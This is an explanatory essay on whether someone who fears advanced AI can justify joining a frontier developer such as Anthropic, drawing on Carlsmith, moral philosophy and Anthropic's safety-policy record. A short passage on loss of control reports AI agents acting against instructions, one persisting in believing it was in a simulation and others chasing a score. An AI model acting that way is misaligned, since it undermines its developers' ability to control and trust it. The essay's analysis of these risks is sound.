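# Whether working for a better-intentioned AI developer can be justified while it races toward dangerous capabilities

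## The question, the terms and the argument for joining

Some people who think advanced AI may kill everyone take jobs at the companies building it. Suppose an engineer with that belief would stop the work everywhere if she could, but has an offer from the developer she trusts most. Its leaders talk openly about the danger, and as far as she can tell, they would do less damage with a very powerful system than anyone else who could build one. If she accepts, she will help build something she thinks nobody should be building yet, but if she declines, the company and its rivals will carry on without her. Can she justify accepting?

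*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), describes a real version of this choice. After nearly seven years at a grant-making organisation, most of them working on AI risk, he was leaving to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thought Anthropic might be the cause. He believed that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The only defence he accepted for trying to build it was that someone else would do so anyway. He still did not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own, let alone that people worried about safety should stay away. His case is easier than the engineer's,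 though, because his job was to shape how the model behaves, while hers may be to make it more capable.

### Frontier developers and the race

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes pretraining as the slowest and most expensive stage, when a model acquires its basic abilities. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The developer then tests the model and sells access to it. Sales and the investment they attract help pay for the next model.

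A company is racing when its rivals lead it to advance capabilities faster than it would choose to if they also slowed. A company can therefore race reluctantly, and one that would go just as fast without competitors is not racing. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of frontier developers, described "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. Some of that pressure is commercial and some comes from fear of China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recounts asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and she inferred from American policy that the working answer was "the larger, the better".

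In mid-November 2026 the leading models were close together. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gave scores on a composite index of tests of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for OpenAI's newly released GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his remark that this is a substantial delay when American developers "are rarely more than a few months apart". Smaller-scale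 research inside Anthropic continued during the delay.

### Which capabilities people call dangerous

Most of the worry is about a few abilities. A model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws can carry out cyberattacks or help someone else do so. A model with enough biological knowledge could help someone build a weapon. A model that is good at AI research could start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to develop more capable systems, which then do the same. AI already does part of that work. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

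Developers grade their own models for these dangers. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity and its "high" level for biology and chemistry. It also reports that Astra was the company's first public model to reach the "high" level for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

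Loss of control is a failure rather than an ability. It happens when a system does something its developers did not intend and cannot stop, and greater ability makes it worse. Small instances have already happened. Fortune (2026) compared two cases in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, took real-world actions against instructions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 kept assuming it was in a simulation even after it found evidence that it was on the live internet. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, described OpenAI's agents as pursuing a score and did not see a longer-term scheme behind their behaviour. Developers can therefore lose control of present systems, but neither case took the form that people like the engineer fear most, in which a system hides its aims and works towards them patiently.

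### Why one person's choice might matter

These are large companies with many applicants, so it isn't obvious that one engineer's decision should matter much. The usual answer starts from the scarcity of talent. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024), a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cited high salaries and fast hiring as signs that talent is a serious bottleneck for the developers. *What should you do next?*, the organisation's page for people already working at these companies, tells them that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Staff can also raise objections, sign public statements or resign.

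Recruits may also influence the companies they reject. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls the wider effect a "Race to the Top", in which competition for staff and customers spreads good practices through the industry. This is an employer's account of his own recruiting, and he gives no figures. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the mechanism appealing but points out that applicants know Anthropic hires partly for cultural fit. They therefore have a reason to cite the practice whether or not it influenced their decision, and rival companies may get a false impression of how much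 recruits care about it.

### Kinds of work inside a developer

Capabilities work is work that mainly makes models able to do more. Safety work is work that mainly aims to make models behave as intended or to limit the harm they can do. The jobs most relevant to the engineer's choice sort roughly as follows.

| Role | What the person does | Usual classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Designs and runs the first, largest stage of training | Capabilities |
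| Reinforcement learning | Builds the tasks on which models practise and the rules that score them | Mostly capabilities |
| Research infrastructure | Maintains the computing clusters and software that training depends on | Capabilities |
| Product | Turns models into services that people pay for | Capabilities, indirectly, through income and investment |
| Security | Stops outsiders from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up | Safety |
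| Alignment research | Looks for ways to make models behave as intended and to detect when they don't | Safety |
| Policy | Writes rules for testing and release, and deals with governments | Safety if the rules restrain the company |

Most jobs fall on the capabilities side. 80,000 Hours judged that the "overwhelming majority" of roles speed up progress towards the systems the companies want, including marketing and communications jobs that involve no work on models. Among the technical jobs, it thought that scaling models up with more computing power and data sped up progress most, and that fine-tuning and building applications did so less.

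A single piece of work can satisfy both definitions, because one concerns the work's effect and the other its aim. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers widely regard it as an alignment technique, but it also made models more useful and so arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guessed that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledged that people disagree sharply about which research does.

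Capabilities teams can also do safety work. Fortune reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both traced their agents' misbehaviour partly to the environments where the models were trained by reinforcement learning. An engineer who fixes those environments is doing safety work, probably on a team that exists to make models more capable.

So the engineer learns only a little from the job title in her offer, and the title may change. By the end of November 2026 Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and UA.News reports that more than 100 further moves were under way. Anthropic could also move engineers back to capabilities work.

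### The argument for joining

The reasoning that would let the engineer accept has five premises.

1. No developer should be building these systems at the present pace.
2. The race will go on whether or not I join.
3. This developer would handle the capabilities less harmfully than its rivals.
4. My work there would reduce the danger more than it hastens it.
5. No moral constraint forbids the contribution.

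Therefore I may work there while opposing its strategy.

The conclusion is only that joining is permissible. The engineer could accept every step of the argument and still do more good at a government institute, a nonprofit research group or a university. Much of Carlsmith's own uncertainty was about this. He worried less that the job was wrong than that he might do more valuable work elsewhere.

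The argument includes premise 1 because it creates the conflict between what the engineer believes and what her employer does. Unlike the other premises, it does not support the conclusion that she may work there. People who think the benefits justify the current pace of AI development, or that the danger is small, reject premise 1 and face no dilemma.

People who accept premise 1 can mean quite different things. Amodei (2026), who heads one of the racing companies, accepts at least a mild form of it. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which models improve. He favours pacing, which means slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up, and calls a stop infeasible and undesirable. Carlsmith accepts a much stronger form, that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to develop superintelligence with present knowledge.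 An employee who agrees with Carlsmith thinks her employer's central project should not be legal yet, while one who agrees with Amodei may have few objections to Anthropic's stated strategy.

Any one of the premises can be false while the others are true, so two people who both advise the engineer to decline may have almost entirely different reasons.

A critic of premise 2 thinks the race is less inevitable than it looks. Fear of China is one of the main grounds for calling it unstoppable, and ChinaTalk gives a reason to discount that fear. Chinese developers stay close behind American ones partly by training on the outputs of American models and copying methods that have already worked. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without that help. If American companies slowed down, the Chinese ones would have less to follow. That would weaken the geopolitical case for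 racing, although the American companies would still have to worry about one another. A critic persuaded by this could agree that the engineer's favourite developer is the best of them and that her work there would be useful, but still object that she is treating the race as fixed when people could change it.

Premise 3 is a comparison, so it can be true of a developer that is far from safe. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's standards, even at their best, are "still woefully inadequate", which is consistent with premise 3 because an inadequate developer may still be better than its rivals. His objection counts against premise 4, because he thinks Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to lead the race on safety, and so draws other companies into both races. If he is right, an employee who makes Anthropic stronger also speeds up its rivals, and she has to count that among the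 effects of her work.

Premise 4 can also be true when premise 3 is false. Carlsmith thought that Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, but he denied that his decision depended on it. He thought that people he knew were right to work on safety at institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful. 80,000 Hours likewise held that someone in a role aimed directly at the risks can reduce them even at a company that makes things more dangerous overall. How much the engineer needs premise 3 therefore depends on her job. If she would be securing model weights, the work might be worth doing at almost any developer. If she would be making pretraining more efficient, the case for joining depends almost entirely on her employer being better than its competitors by enough to make up for the lost time.

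A safety role does not guarantee premise 4 either. Carlsmith raised the possibility that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey the document describing how they should behave, in which case his own work improving that document would do little to reduce it. He gave this objection some weight but still thought the work was worth trying.

Premise 5 is about what a person may do, whatever the results. Carlsmith says that working at a harmful institution may be impermissible even if it has good consequences, just as many people think it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save two. He had a "reasonably strong intuition" that some people he knew at AI companies were acting rightly, but he did not try to settle the matter by argument. 80,000 Hours reports that others think it is never acceptable to do work that helps speed up AI while nobody has a plan to make it safe. Someone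 with that view could accept that everyone would be safer if the engineer joined and still advise her to turn the offer down. Better evidence about the developer's conduct, or about how much difference one engineer makes, would give that person no reason to change the advice.

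## Whether a person can oppose a developer's strategy and still work for it

The argument for joining asks the engineer to believe that no developer should be building these systems at the present pace, and then to go and work for one that is. That can sound like a contradiction before anyone has looked at the other premises. Whether it is one depends on what she opposes, because "I'm against what this company is doing" can express at least four judgements:

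- Everyone should stop racing.
- The law should not allow this company to do what it does.
- This company should stop even if nobody else does.
- I should not work there.

### What follows from what

If the engineer thinks everyone should stop, and a law or treaty is the way to stop everyone, it has to bind her employer too. She can't support a general ban and also want an exemption for the developer she likes. Most of the other inferences from "everyone should stop" fail.

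| Someone who thinks that... | need not think that... | because... |
| --- | --- | --- |
| everyone should stop | this company should stop alone | a lone stop might leave the lead to worse developers |
| the law should forbid what this company does | everyone should stop | she might want a government project to do the work instead |
| this company should stop alone | she should not work there | it may carry on whether or not she declines, and she might make it less dangerous |
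| she should not work there | this company should stop | she may just have something better to do |

Whether "everyone should stop" implies "this company should stop alone" depends on a person's reason for wanting everyone to stop. A fisherman who wants a quota because the whole fleet is emptying the sea can vote for it and keep fishing until it passes, since staying in harbour would mostly leave the fish to other boats. Someone who opposes whaling because she thinks it is wrong to kill a whale can't reason like that, because each whale she killed would be a further wrong, whatever the other ships did.

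People can oppose the AI race for either kind of reason. If the engineer objects to where the race is heading, what her company should do depends on what its rivals would do if it stopped. If she thinks it is wrong for anyone to build a machine that may kill everybody, her company should stop whatever its rivals do, and she shouldn't help it build one. She has then rejected premise 5, so the argument for joining fails for her.

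Believing that a company should shut down tomorrow doesn't settle whether to work there. A person who wants every slaughterhouse closed could still take a job enforcing the stunning rules in one, because if she refuses, the slaughterhouse will stay open and the animals will suffer more. It would be harder for her to defend a job that increased the number of animals killed.

### A worked ranking

Suppose the engineer gives the possible outcomes these values. The numbers are invented, and for the question of consistency only their order matters.

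| Outcome | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone stops | 10 |
| The race goes on with her inside this developer | 4 |
| The race goes on without her | 3 |
| This developer alone stops | 2 |

She wants everyone to stop because that outcome has the highest value on the list, 10. She doesn't want her developer to stop alone because that would lead to the outcome worth 2, so she would support a law that bound every developer, including hers, but oppose one that bound only hers. She takes the job because she prefers the outcome worth 4 to the one worth 3. These preferences are consistent because they all come from a single ordering of the outcomes.

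A critic may still think the numbers are badly wrong. Someone who expects a lone stop to shock governments into acting might put it at 6, and anyone who agreed would have to urge the company to stop. This disagreement is about how governments and rivals would react, so the engineer could be wrong about it without contradicting herself.

The ranking does commit her to supporting a general stop whenever one is on offer, even though it would end her project and perhaps her job. She can't say "not while we're ahead", because she ranks a general stop above every version of the race, including the one in which she is on the winning side. She also has to notice when circumstances change what a lone stop would lead to. If the rivals credibly promise to stop as soon as her company does, then stopping would bring about the outcome worth 10, and she should press for it.

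Real proposals will probably be messier. One might bind American companies but not Chinese ones, or slow training without ending it, and she can't judge either from the four numbers. She has to value each proposal as it comes. She could therefore find every actual proposal worse than the ideal one, and so support a stop in general for years without ever supporting a particular one. She could guard against that by deciding in advance which imperfect agreements she would accept.

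### Professor Procrastinate

The engineer believes that one thing would be best but chooses another because the best thing won't happen. Philosophers have studied this pattern through a case that Jackson and Pargetter (1986) made famous in *Oughts, options, and actualism*. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung, 2019) sets out a version in which he is the best person for the job, and the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. The book would then get no review, which is the worst result. The question is whether he should accept.

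The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), which traces the original case to Holly Smith in 1978, describes two main answers. Actualists think what he ought to do depends partly on what he would do later, so he ought to decline. Possibilists think it depends on what he could do. He could write the review, and only his own weakness stands in the way, so they think he ought to accept.

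Jackson and Pargetter defended a version of actualism on which Procrastinate ought to say no, and also ought to say yes and then write the review, though he can't do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their explanation, which is that he ought to say no only because he wouldn't write the review if he said yes. If he did say yes and write it, he would no longer have a duty to say no. So he can still do everything he ought to do, which Jackson and Pargetter thought any ethical theory must allow. To get this result, they had to give up the natural rule that a person who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

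They also separated the question of how to evaluate options from that of which options to compare. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes them as saying that the right set of options depends on which question one wants answered. When the engineer asks what the industry should do, she can therefore consider everything the developers could do together, and her answer is that they should stop. To decide whether to take the job, she can compare the options open to her while they carry on.

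Her case differs from Procrastinate's, though, because his obstacle is his own later conduct and hers is mostly other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines possibilism as the view that a person ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts that she herself can perform over her life. Possibilists therefore don't ask anyone to act as if everybody else will behave well. She can't halt OpenAI and Google, so actualists and possibilists can agree that she should take the rivals' behaviour as given, to the extent that she can't change it.

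Actualists and possibilists disagree about how she should treat her own future behaviour. Suppose her best plan is to join, do useful work, and resign publicly if the company crosses a line she has set in advance. Suppose also that she wouldn't resign, because by then she would want to keep her salary and friendships. If staying past the line would be worse than never joining, she is in Procrastinate's position. An actualist would tell her to decline the offer, while a possibilist would tell her to join and then resign if the company crosses the line.

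Both answers have well-known problems. Possibilists can end up telling people to take the first step towards disaster. If Procrastinate's failure to write would cost somebody's life, it seems reckless to say that he ought to accept. Possibilists reply that he also has a conditional duty to decline if he won't write. Actualists seem to let people escape duties by having bad characters. The encyclopedia describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody, yet actualists have to say that he ought to kill the one. A company would be arguing in the same way if it justified racing now by saying that it would otherwise race recklessly later.

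A third group, the securitists, count a person's predicted failings only when she lacks a certain kind of control over them now. This seems the most sensible of the three views for a decision like the engineer's. If the engineer can arrange her life today so that she would resign when it mattered, for instance by keeping her spending low and telling friends exactly what would make her leave, she can rely on a plan to join and later leave. If nothing she does today would make her resign, she shouldn't use that plan to justify taking the job.

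### Carlsmith's reasons

Carlsmith's November 2025 essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, states the position most explicitly. He accepts that everyone should stop for now and that the law should forbid what the companies are doing, but he does not accept that Anthropic should now stop alone or that he should not work there.

Carlsmith gave a double-digit estimate of the risk and had a low opinion of every developer's plan. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising approach he could find, and the work made him more pessimistic. He summarises the plan as getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. Developers would be lucky if aligning superintelligence didn't require rapid, major scientific advances. Otherwise, they would have to use less capable AIs to make those advances very quickly. Those AIs might be faulty or working against their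 developers, and people would find their output increasingly hard to check. Researchers also couldn't learn by trial and error from the most important failures. Carlsmith thinks any company on course to build superintelligence, including Anthropic, is heading for this bet or a worse one.

He also denies that the medical and economic benefits justify the risk at the present level of understanding. He adds in a footnote that this is probably true even for an entirely selfish person, who would do better to wait at least a few years for safety research.

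Despite these views, Carlsmith doesn't want Anthropic to close. He thinks the remedy is capability restraint, meaning limits on how fast or how far AI capabilities advance, and that these limits have to bind everyone, which Anthropic couldn't achieve by shutting down alone. In another footnote, he considers whether Anthropic should follow the policy it wants everyone to follow, and rejects the idea because some competitors would keep advancing whatever anyone else did. But he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should stop racing, even alone, and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it publishes. He wishes he were more confident that it would.

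He views Anthropic's overall effect favourably because frontier developers can do things that outsiders mostly can't, such as running alignment research on the most advanced models, demonstrating alarming behaviour in them, or backing regulation with the authority of an industry leader. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and he feels worse when he imagines the industry without it. He notes in a footnote that this comparison may mislead, because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else if the company didn't exist. In another, he says he is wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling commercial cost. This second caveat is especially relevant here because supporting a general stop could cost a developer more than almost any other right action.

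In a footnote, Carlsmith explains why he could take the job even if Anthropic were net negative, meaning that it made the expected outcome for the world worse overall. He calls the question of whether it is net negative "not a decisive crux". As a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful institution should expect to do harm. But the employee's own work can push the other way, sometimes by enough to outweigh that harm. Each case has to be judged separately, allowing for bias and for long-tested rules of thumb. He names Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on safety at Anthropic, among the people whose choice seems right to him.

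His intuition is about people focused on safety, so it gives little support to an engineer whose work would advance the company's strategy.

He also concedes in the essay that he is adding to an unhealthy concentration of safety researchers at one company. He negotiated the freedom to write publicly without approval, except about his work there, and says that losing his public writing would be a strong reason to leave. He plans to live so that he could afford to leave and could bear a fall in the value of his shares. He wrote the essay partly so that nobody would mistake his taking the job for full endorsement. He criticises Anthropic's past use of secret non-disparagement agreements, and says that if the company broke a commitment to early investors not to push the frontier, that would be a reason to trust its safety commitments less.

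Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, disagreed about the essay. One wrote that it "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and accused Carlsmith of contorting his reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. Another replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the objections differently. The first reader seems to have treated the four judgements as one. The bleak passages are strong grounds for a general stop and for a law against what the companies are doing, but concluding that Carlsmith should stay out requires a further argument.

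The same reader went on to complain that Carlsmith had ignored the option of opposing the companies, for instance by working for an international treaty as a lobbyist, a diplomat or a public communicator. This is a better objection. In the worked ranking, the value of the race going on without the engineer includes whatever she does instead, and for a gifted advocate that value could be well above 3. Carlsmith answers only in general terms. He says it isn't clear that people can promote restraint better from outside, since many useful things a developer can do, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, also promote restraint. He declines to explain how he weighed his own alternatives.

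Another reader asked what conditions would make it right for Anthropic to drop out. The essay doesn't specify any, so nobody can tell when Carlsmith's position would require him to change his mind about Anthropic stopping alone. Someone else asked why he hadn't signed the Statement on Superintelligence, a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. He replied that he had hesitated over the condition about public support, wanted to think it through, and might still sign. Because the statement is a petition rather than a treaty, not signing it doesn't break the commitment that comes with his ranking, but his hesitation does show how easily a sincere supporter of a stop can get stuck on the wording of a particular proposal.

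### Inconsistency, hypocrisy and the right to criticise

A person is inconsistent when her judgements can't all be true, and a hypocrite when she professes a commitment she doesn't have. The engineer with the worked ranking is consistent. She would become inconsistent if she also held that nobody may help build these systems, while still thinking that she may. If a treaty came up for a vote and she looked for reasons to oppose it because she liked her job, her stated ranking would still be consistent, but she would be a hypocrite because she wasn't acting on it.

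Someone who is consistent and sincere may still be in a poor position to criticise. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen asked who may condemn terrorists, and described two ways of discrediting a critic without disputing the criticism. "Look who's talking" means that the critic has done something similar or worse. "You're involved in it yourself" means that the critic shares responsibility for the act she condemns. A Nazi officer who orders a subordinate to do something under threat of death can't condemn him for obeying, although everyone else can. Cohen also counted less direct help as involvement, such as selling someone the arms he needed.

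The engineer is open to both replies. If she condemns OpenAI for racing, its staff can reply that she is doing the same thing. If she condemns her own employer, her manager can point out that she helped to train the model. Neither reply shows that she is wrong. In one of Cohen's examples, Shapiro reproaches Goldstein for missing an evening at the club, though Shapiro himself missed two the week before. His own absences weaken his standing to condemn Goldstein, whether or not his complaint is sound.

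Cohen thought that involvement could remove a critic's standing to condemn even when her own part was not wrong. *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* argues that it does so only when it shows that she lacks commitment to the values she is appealing to. On this account, the complaint about involvement is a complaint about hypocrisy. Some of Cohen's other cases are different, because a person whom the critic forced to act may not be responsible at all. If the paper is right, an engineer who joined to protect model weights from thieves, and who would vote for a general stop, could condemn the race as freely as anyone. On Cohen's view, the people who know most about what a developer does would often be the least able to condemn it, which is some reason to prefer the paper's account.

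Critics are also less open to the charge of hypocrisy when they include themselves in the criticism, since hypocrites usually make an exception for their own case. Carlsmith makes no such exception. He counts Anthropic among the possible causes of a catastrophe and writes that everyone who chooses to work there should face this directly.

Much of what employees say about their companies isn't blame. An engineer who reports that a model is unsafe, or argues that a law should bind every developer, needs evidence, and nobody can rebut her by pointing out that she works for the company. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did not need to be blameless to describe the competitive pressure on their companies. Even for blame, *Why does possessing standing to blame matter* argues that standing matters only so far as it indirectly informs our understanding of the alleged wrong. By that measure,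 working at the company may sometimes make a critic more worth hearing.

### When the work makes a stop less likely

Even if the engineer can answer all these charges, she could still defeat her own purpose if her work made the outcome she ranks highest less likely. Her work could do this by making the company richer and more influential, and so better able to resist limits. Carlsmith acknowledges that companies have strong incentives to resist limits, and that a safety-minded recruit may lead the public to trust a company more than it deserves. But he thinks developers can promote restraint by producing credible evidence of danger and supporting regulation.

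Suppose that, in the worked ranking, a general stop has a 10 per cent chance of happening if she stays out. Staying out is then worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. If she joins and destroys every chance of a stop, she gets the race with her inside it, which is worth 4. Joining scores higher even then, an absurd result that comes from the invented numbers. They put the race at 4 with her inside and 3 without her, and that difference makes one employee's presence worth a seventh of the benefit of ending the race.

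The result reverses if her presence raises the value of the race only from 3 to 3.001. If joining leaves the chance of a stop at 10 per cent, it is worth 3.7009, still slightly more than staying out. But if joining lowers that chance by more than about 0.013 percentage points, she should decline. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so in practice she will have to judge whether her particular job makes a stop more or less likely.

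The more strongly she opposes the race, the more this judgement matters. If a general stop is worth 100 to her instead of 10, reducing the chance of one by about one in 108,000 is enough to make joining the wrong choice. A smaller reduction would therefore rule out the job for someone like Carlsmith, who thinks the race may destroy humanity's future, than for someone like Amodei, who mainly wants the race to go slower. By the same arithmetic, a tiny increase in the chance of a stop might by itself justify a job gathering evidence that could persuade governments to act. If she would be making pretraining cheaper, she would need some other reason to think her work brings a stop closer, because its most direct effect is to strengthen a company that would lose a great deal from one.

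## What makes one developer better than another, and whether it stays better

The engineer trusts one developer more than the others, and Premise 3 expresses that trust as a claim that the same capabilities would do less harm in this developer's hands than in a rival's. People who make this claim usually point to the company's values, but "better values" can mean at least five things, and a company can have some of them without the rest.

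### Five things "better" can mean

| What "better" means | What would be evidence of it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sincere concern among leaders and staff | What they said and did before it paid | Worried people can still make bad decisions |
| Published commitments | Written policies with thresholds and dates | The company can rewrite them |
| Governance that binds | People outside management who can overrule it | They may never use the power |
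| Good conduct when safety is costly | Sales, time or a lead that the company gave up | The next sacrifice may be much larger |
| Lower expected harm | How likely each bad outcome is, and how bad | Nobody can measure it well |

Premise 3 is about the last row. The other four rows are evidence for it, and sometimes poor evidence. Suppose the founders of one company left good jobs because AI frightened them, and hired people who felt the same. They want to study dangerous hacking models before anyone else has one, so they build the best hacking model in the world. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance that someone steals it, and a thief could do $100 billion of damage. A second company gives safety no thought. Its yearly chance of theft is 10 per cent, but its model is weak and a thief could do only $5 billion of damage. The first company has better motives and better security, but its expected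 harm is $2 billion a year, four times the second company's $0.5 billion.

Premise 3 is still true of the first company, because it compares how developers would handle the same capabilities. If the second company had the stronger model, its expected harm would be $10 billion a year. But an engineer who relies on premise 3 alone overlooks that the company she trusts may have more dangerous models than its rival, and may mishandle them. She has to count that under premise 4, especially if her job is to make those models more capable.

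Concern can also make people more willing to take a risk if they think the main danger is someone else getting there first. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter guesses that Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe below 1 per cent if his own company reaches superintelligence first. Whether or not Amodei believes this, a leader who did would have a strong motive to hurry and would feel that hurrying was responsible.

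### Better than the rivals, and good enough

Another commenter in the same discussion, RogerDearnaley, uses illustrative numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If there is an 80 per cent chance that things go well when Anthropic develops superintelligence quickly, and a 60 per cent chance when anyone else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet.

The benefit of staying in is smaller than the 20-point gap suggests, because Anthropic might not win the race. If it has a one-in-three chance of winning, the chance of a good outcome is ⅓ × 80 + ⅔ × 60, or about 67 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if it drops out, assuming that its racing doesn't make its rivals more reckless. Seven points matter a great deal when everyone's life is at stake. But a 33 per cent chance of disaster remains, and that chance would still be 20 per cent if Anthropic were certain to win. Someone can therefore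 accept all these numbers and still think that no company should be doing this.

Judging whether a developer is good enough requires a standard other than comparison with its competitors. The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, attempts to provide one in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories, using public material and information from the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+. No company earned an A in any category, and the reviewers called the whole industry's efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate". In the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025), every company got a D or an F for existential safety. The reviewers could, without contradiction, tell the engineer that Anthropic is the best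 of the nine and that she shouldn't trust it with superintelligence.

### Anthropic's record to the summer of 2026

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei describes the aim as building AI carefully and using safety research, example and advocacy to make the rest of the industry careful too, so that the overall risk would be lower than if the company didn't exist. This is a claim about expected harm, made five years later, and he gave up nothing by making it. Anthropic's early decision to hold back a model is better evidence. The company wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so Anthropic may have given up the chance to be first with a popular chatbot, though outsiders have only its own account of how ready the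 model was.

In those years Anthropic's leaders also gave people the impression that the company would stay near the frontier without advancing it. They argued that some safety research works only on large models, so the company needed such models but did not need to outdo everyone else's. Mikhail Samin, who in late 2025 published a long case against trusting Anthropic, says that two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, took this as a commitment. Some employees later said it had been a priority at the time but never an explicit policy.

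Anthropic's restraint, whether or not it had been promised, didn't last. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and claimed that it beat its peers on most common tests. A release in June 2026 topped every major benchmark, according to The Next Web, and briefly made Anthropic the clear leader in publicly available AI. Amodei now argues that a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, while conceding that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anyone can confirm from published test scores that Anthropic has stopped holding back, but it is much harder to establish whether it broke a promise, because the conversations were private.

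Anthropic's main written commitment was its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, which tied safeguards to what a model can do. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, explains the policy's levels. A level 2 model may give instructions for a biological weapon, but unreliably and in no more detail than an internet search would. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. Once a model reached level 3, Anthropic had to protect it better against theft and block dangerous answers. If the company couldn't do that immediately, it had to weaken the model or postpone the release.

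The policy affected at least one launch. In February 2025, shortly before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the safety team warned Amodei that the model might help someone make a biological weapon. Rivals were hurrying out their own models, and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, it concluded that the model was less capable than feared, and the company released it. Amodei called the delay "painful". He accepted it despite the pressure, but it was short, and because the tests came out well, nobody learned what he would have done if they hadn't.

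Anthropic meanwhile loosened the policy several times. The October 2023 version committed it to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training. Samin found that later versions omitted this commitment and that Anthropic didn't announce the change. Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each danger level before training models at the level below. In May 2025, a week before releasing its first model with level 3 protections, it narrowed its requirement for guarding against theft by its own employees.

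The largest change came in February 2026, when Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the new version dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By Amodei's account, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so this condition could excuse Anthropic from pausing most of the time. The change made the policy less burdensome for the company, and it is easy to verify because both versions are public.

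One defence is that such policies never needed to be ironclad, because lawmakers find it easier to require a precaution of everyone once several developers have tried it or agreed that it matters. That may be a good reason for a company to write a safety policy, but the engineer still can't treat the policy as a promise about what her employer will do when it falls behind.

Anthropic made its biggest sacrifice for restraint in the same months, if Amodei's account is right. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, quotes him as writing that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders can confirm that in April Anthropic gave Mythos only to a few trusted organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws, but they can't confirm that it could have sold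 the model in February. The restraint also didn't fully work, since the post reports that an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement.

The engineer can learn nothing about Anthropic's values from a second interruption that June. The White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because the order covered foreign-born employees, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer. The government lifted the ban on 30 June.

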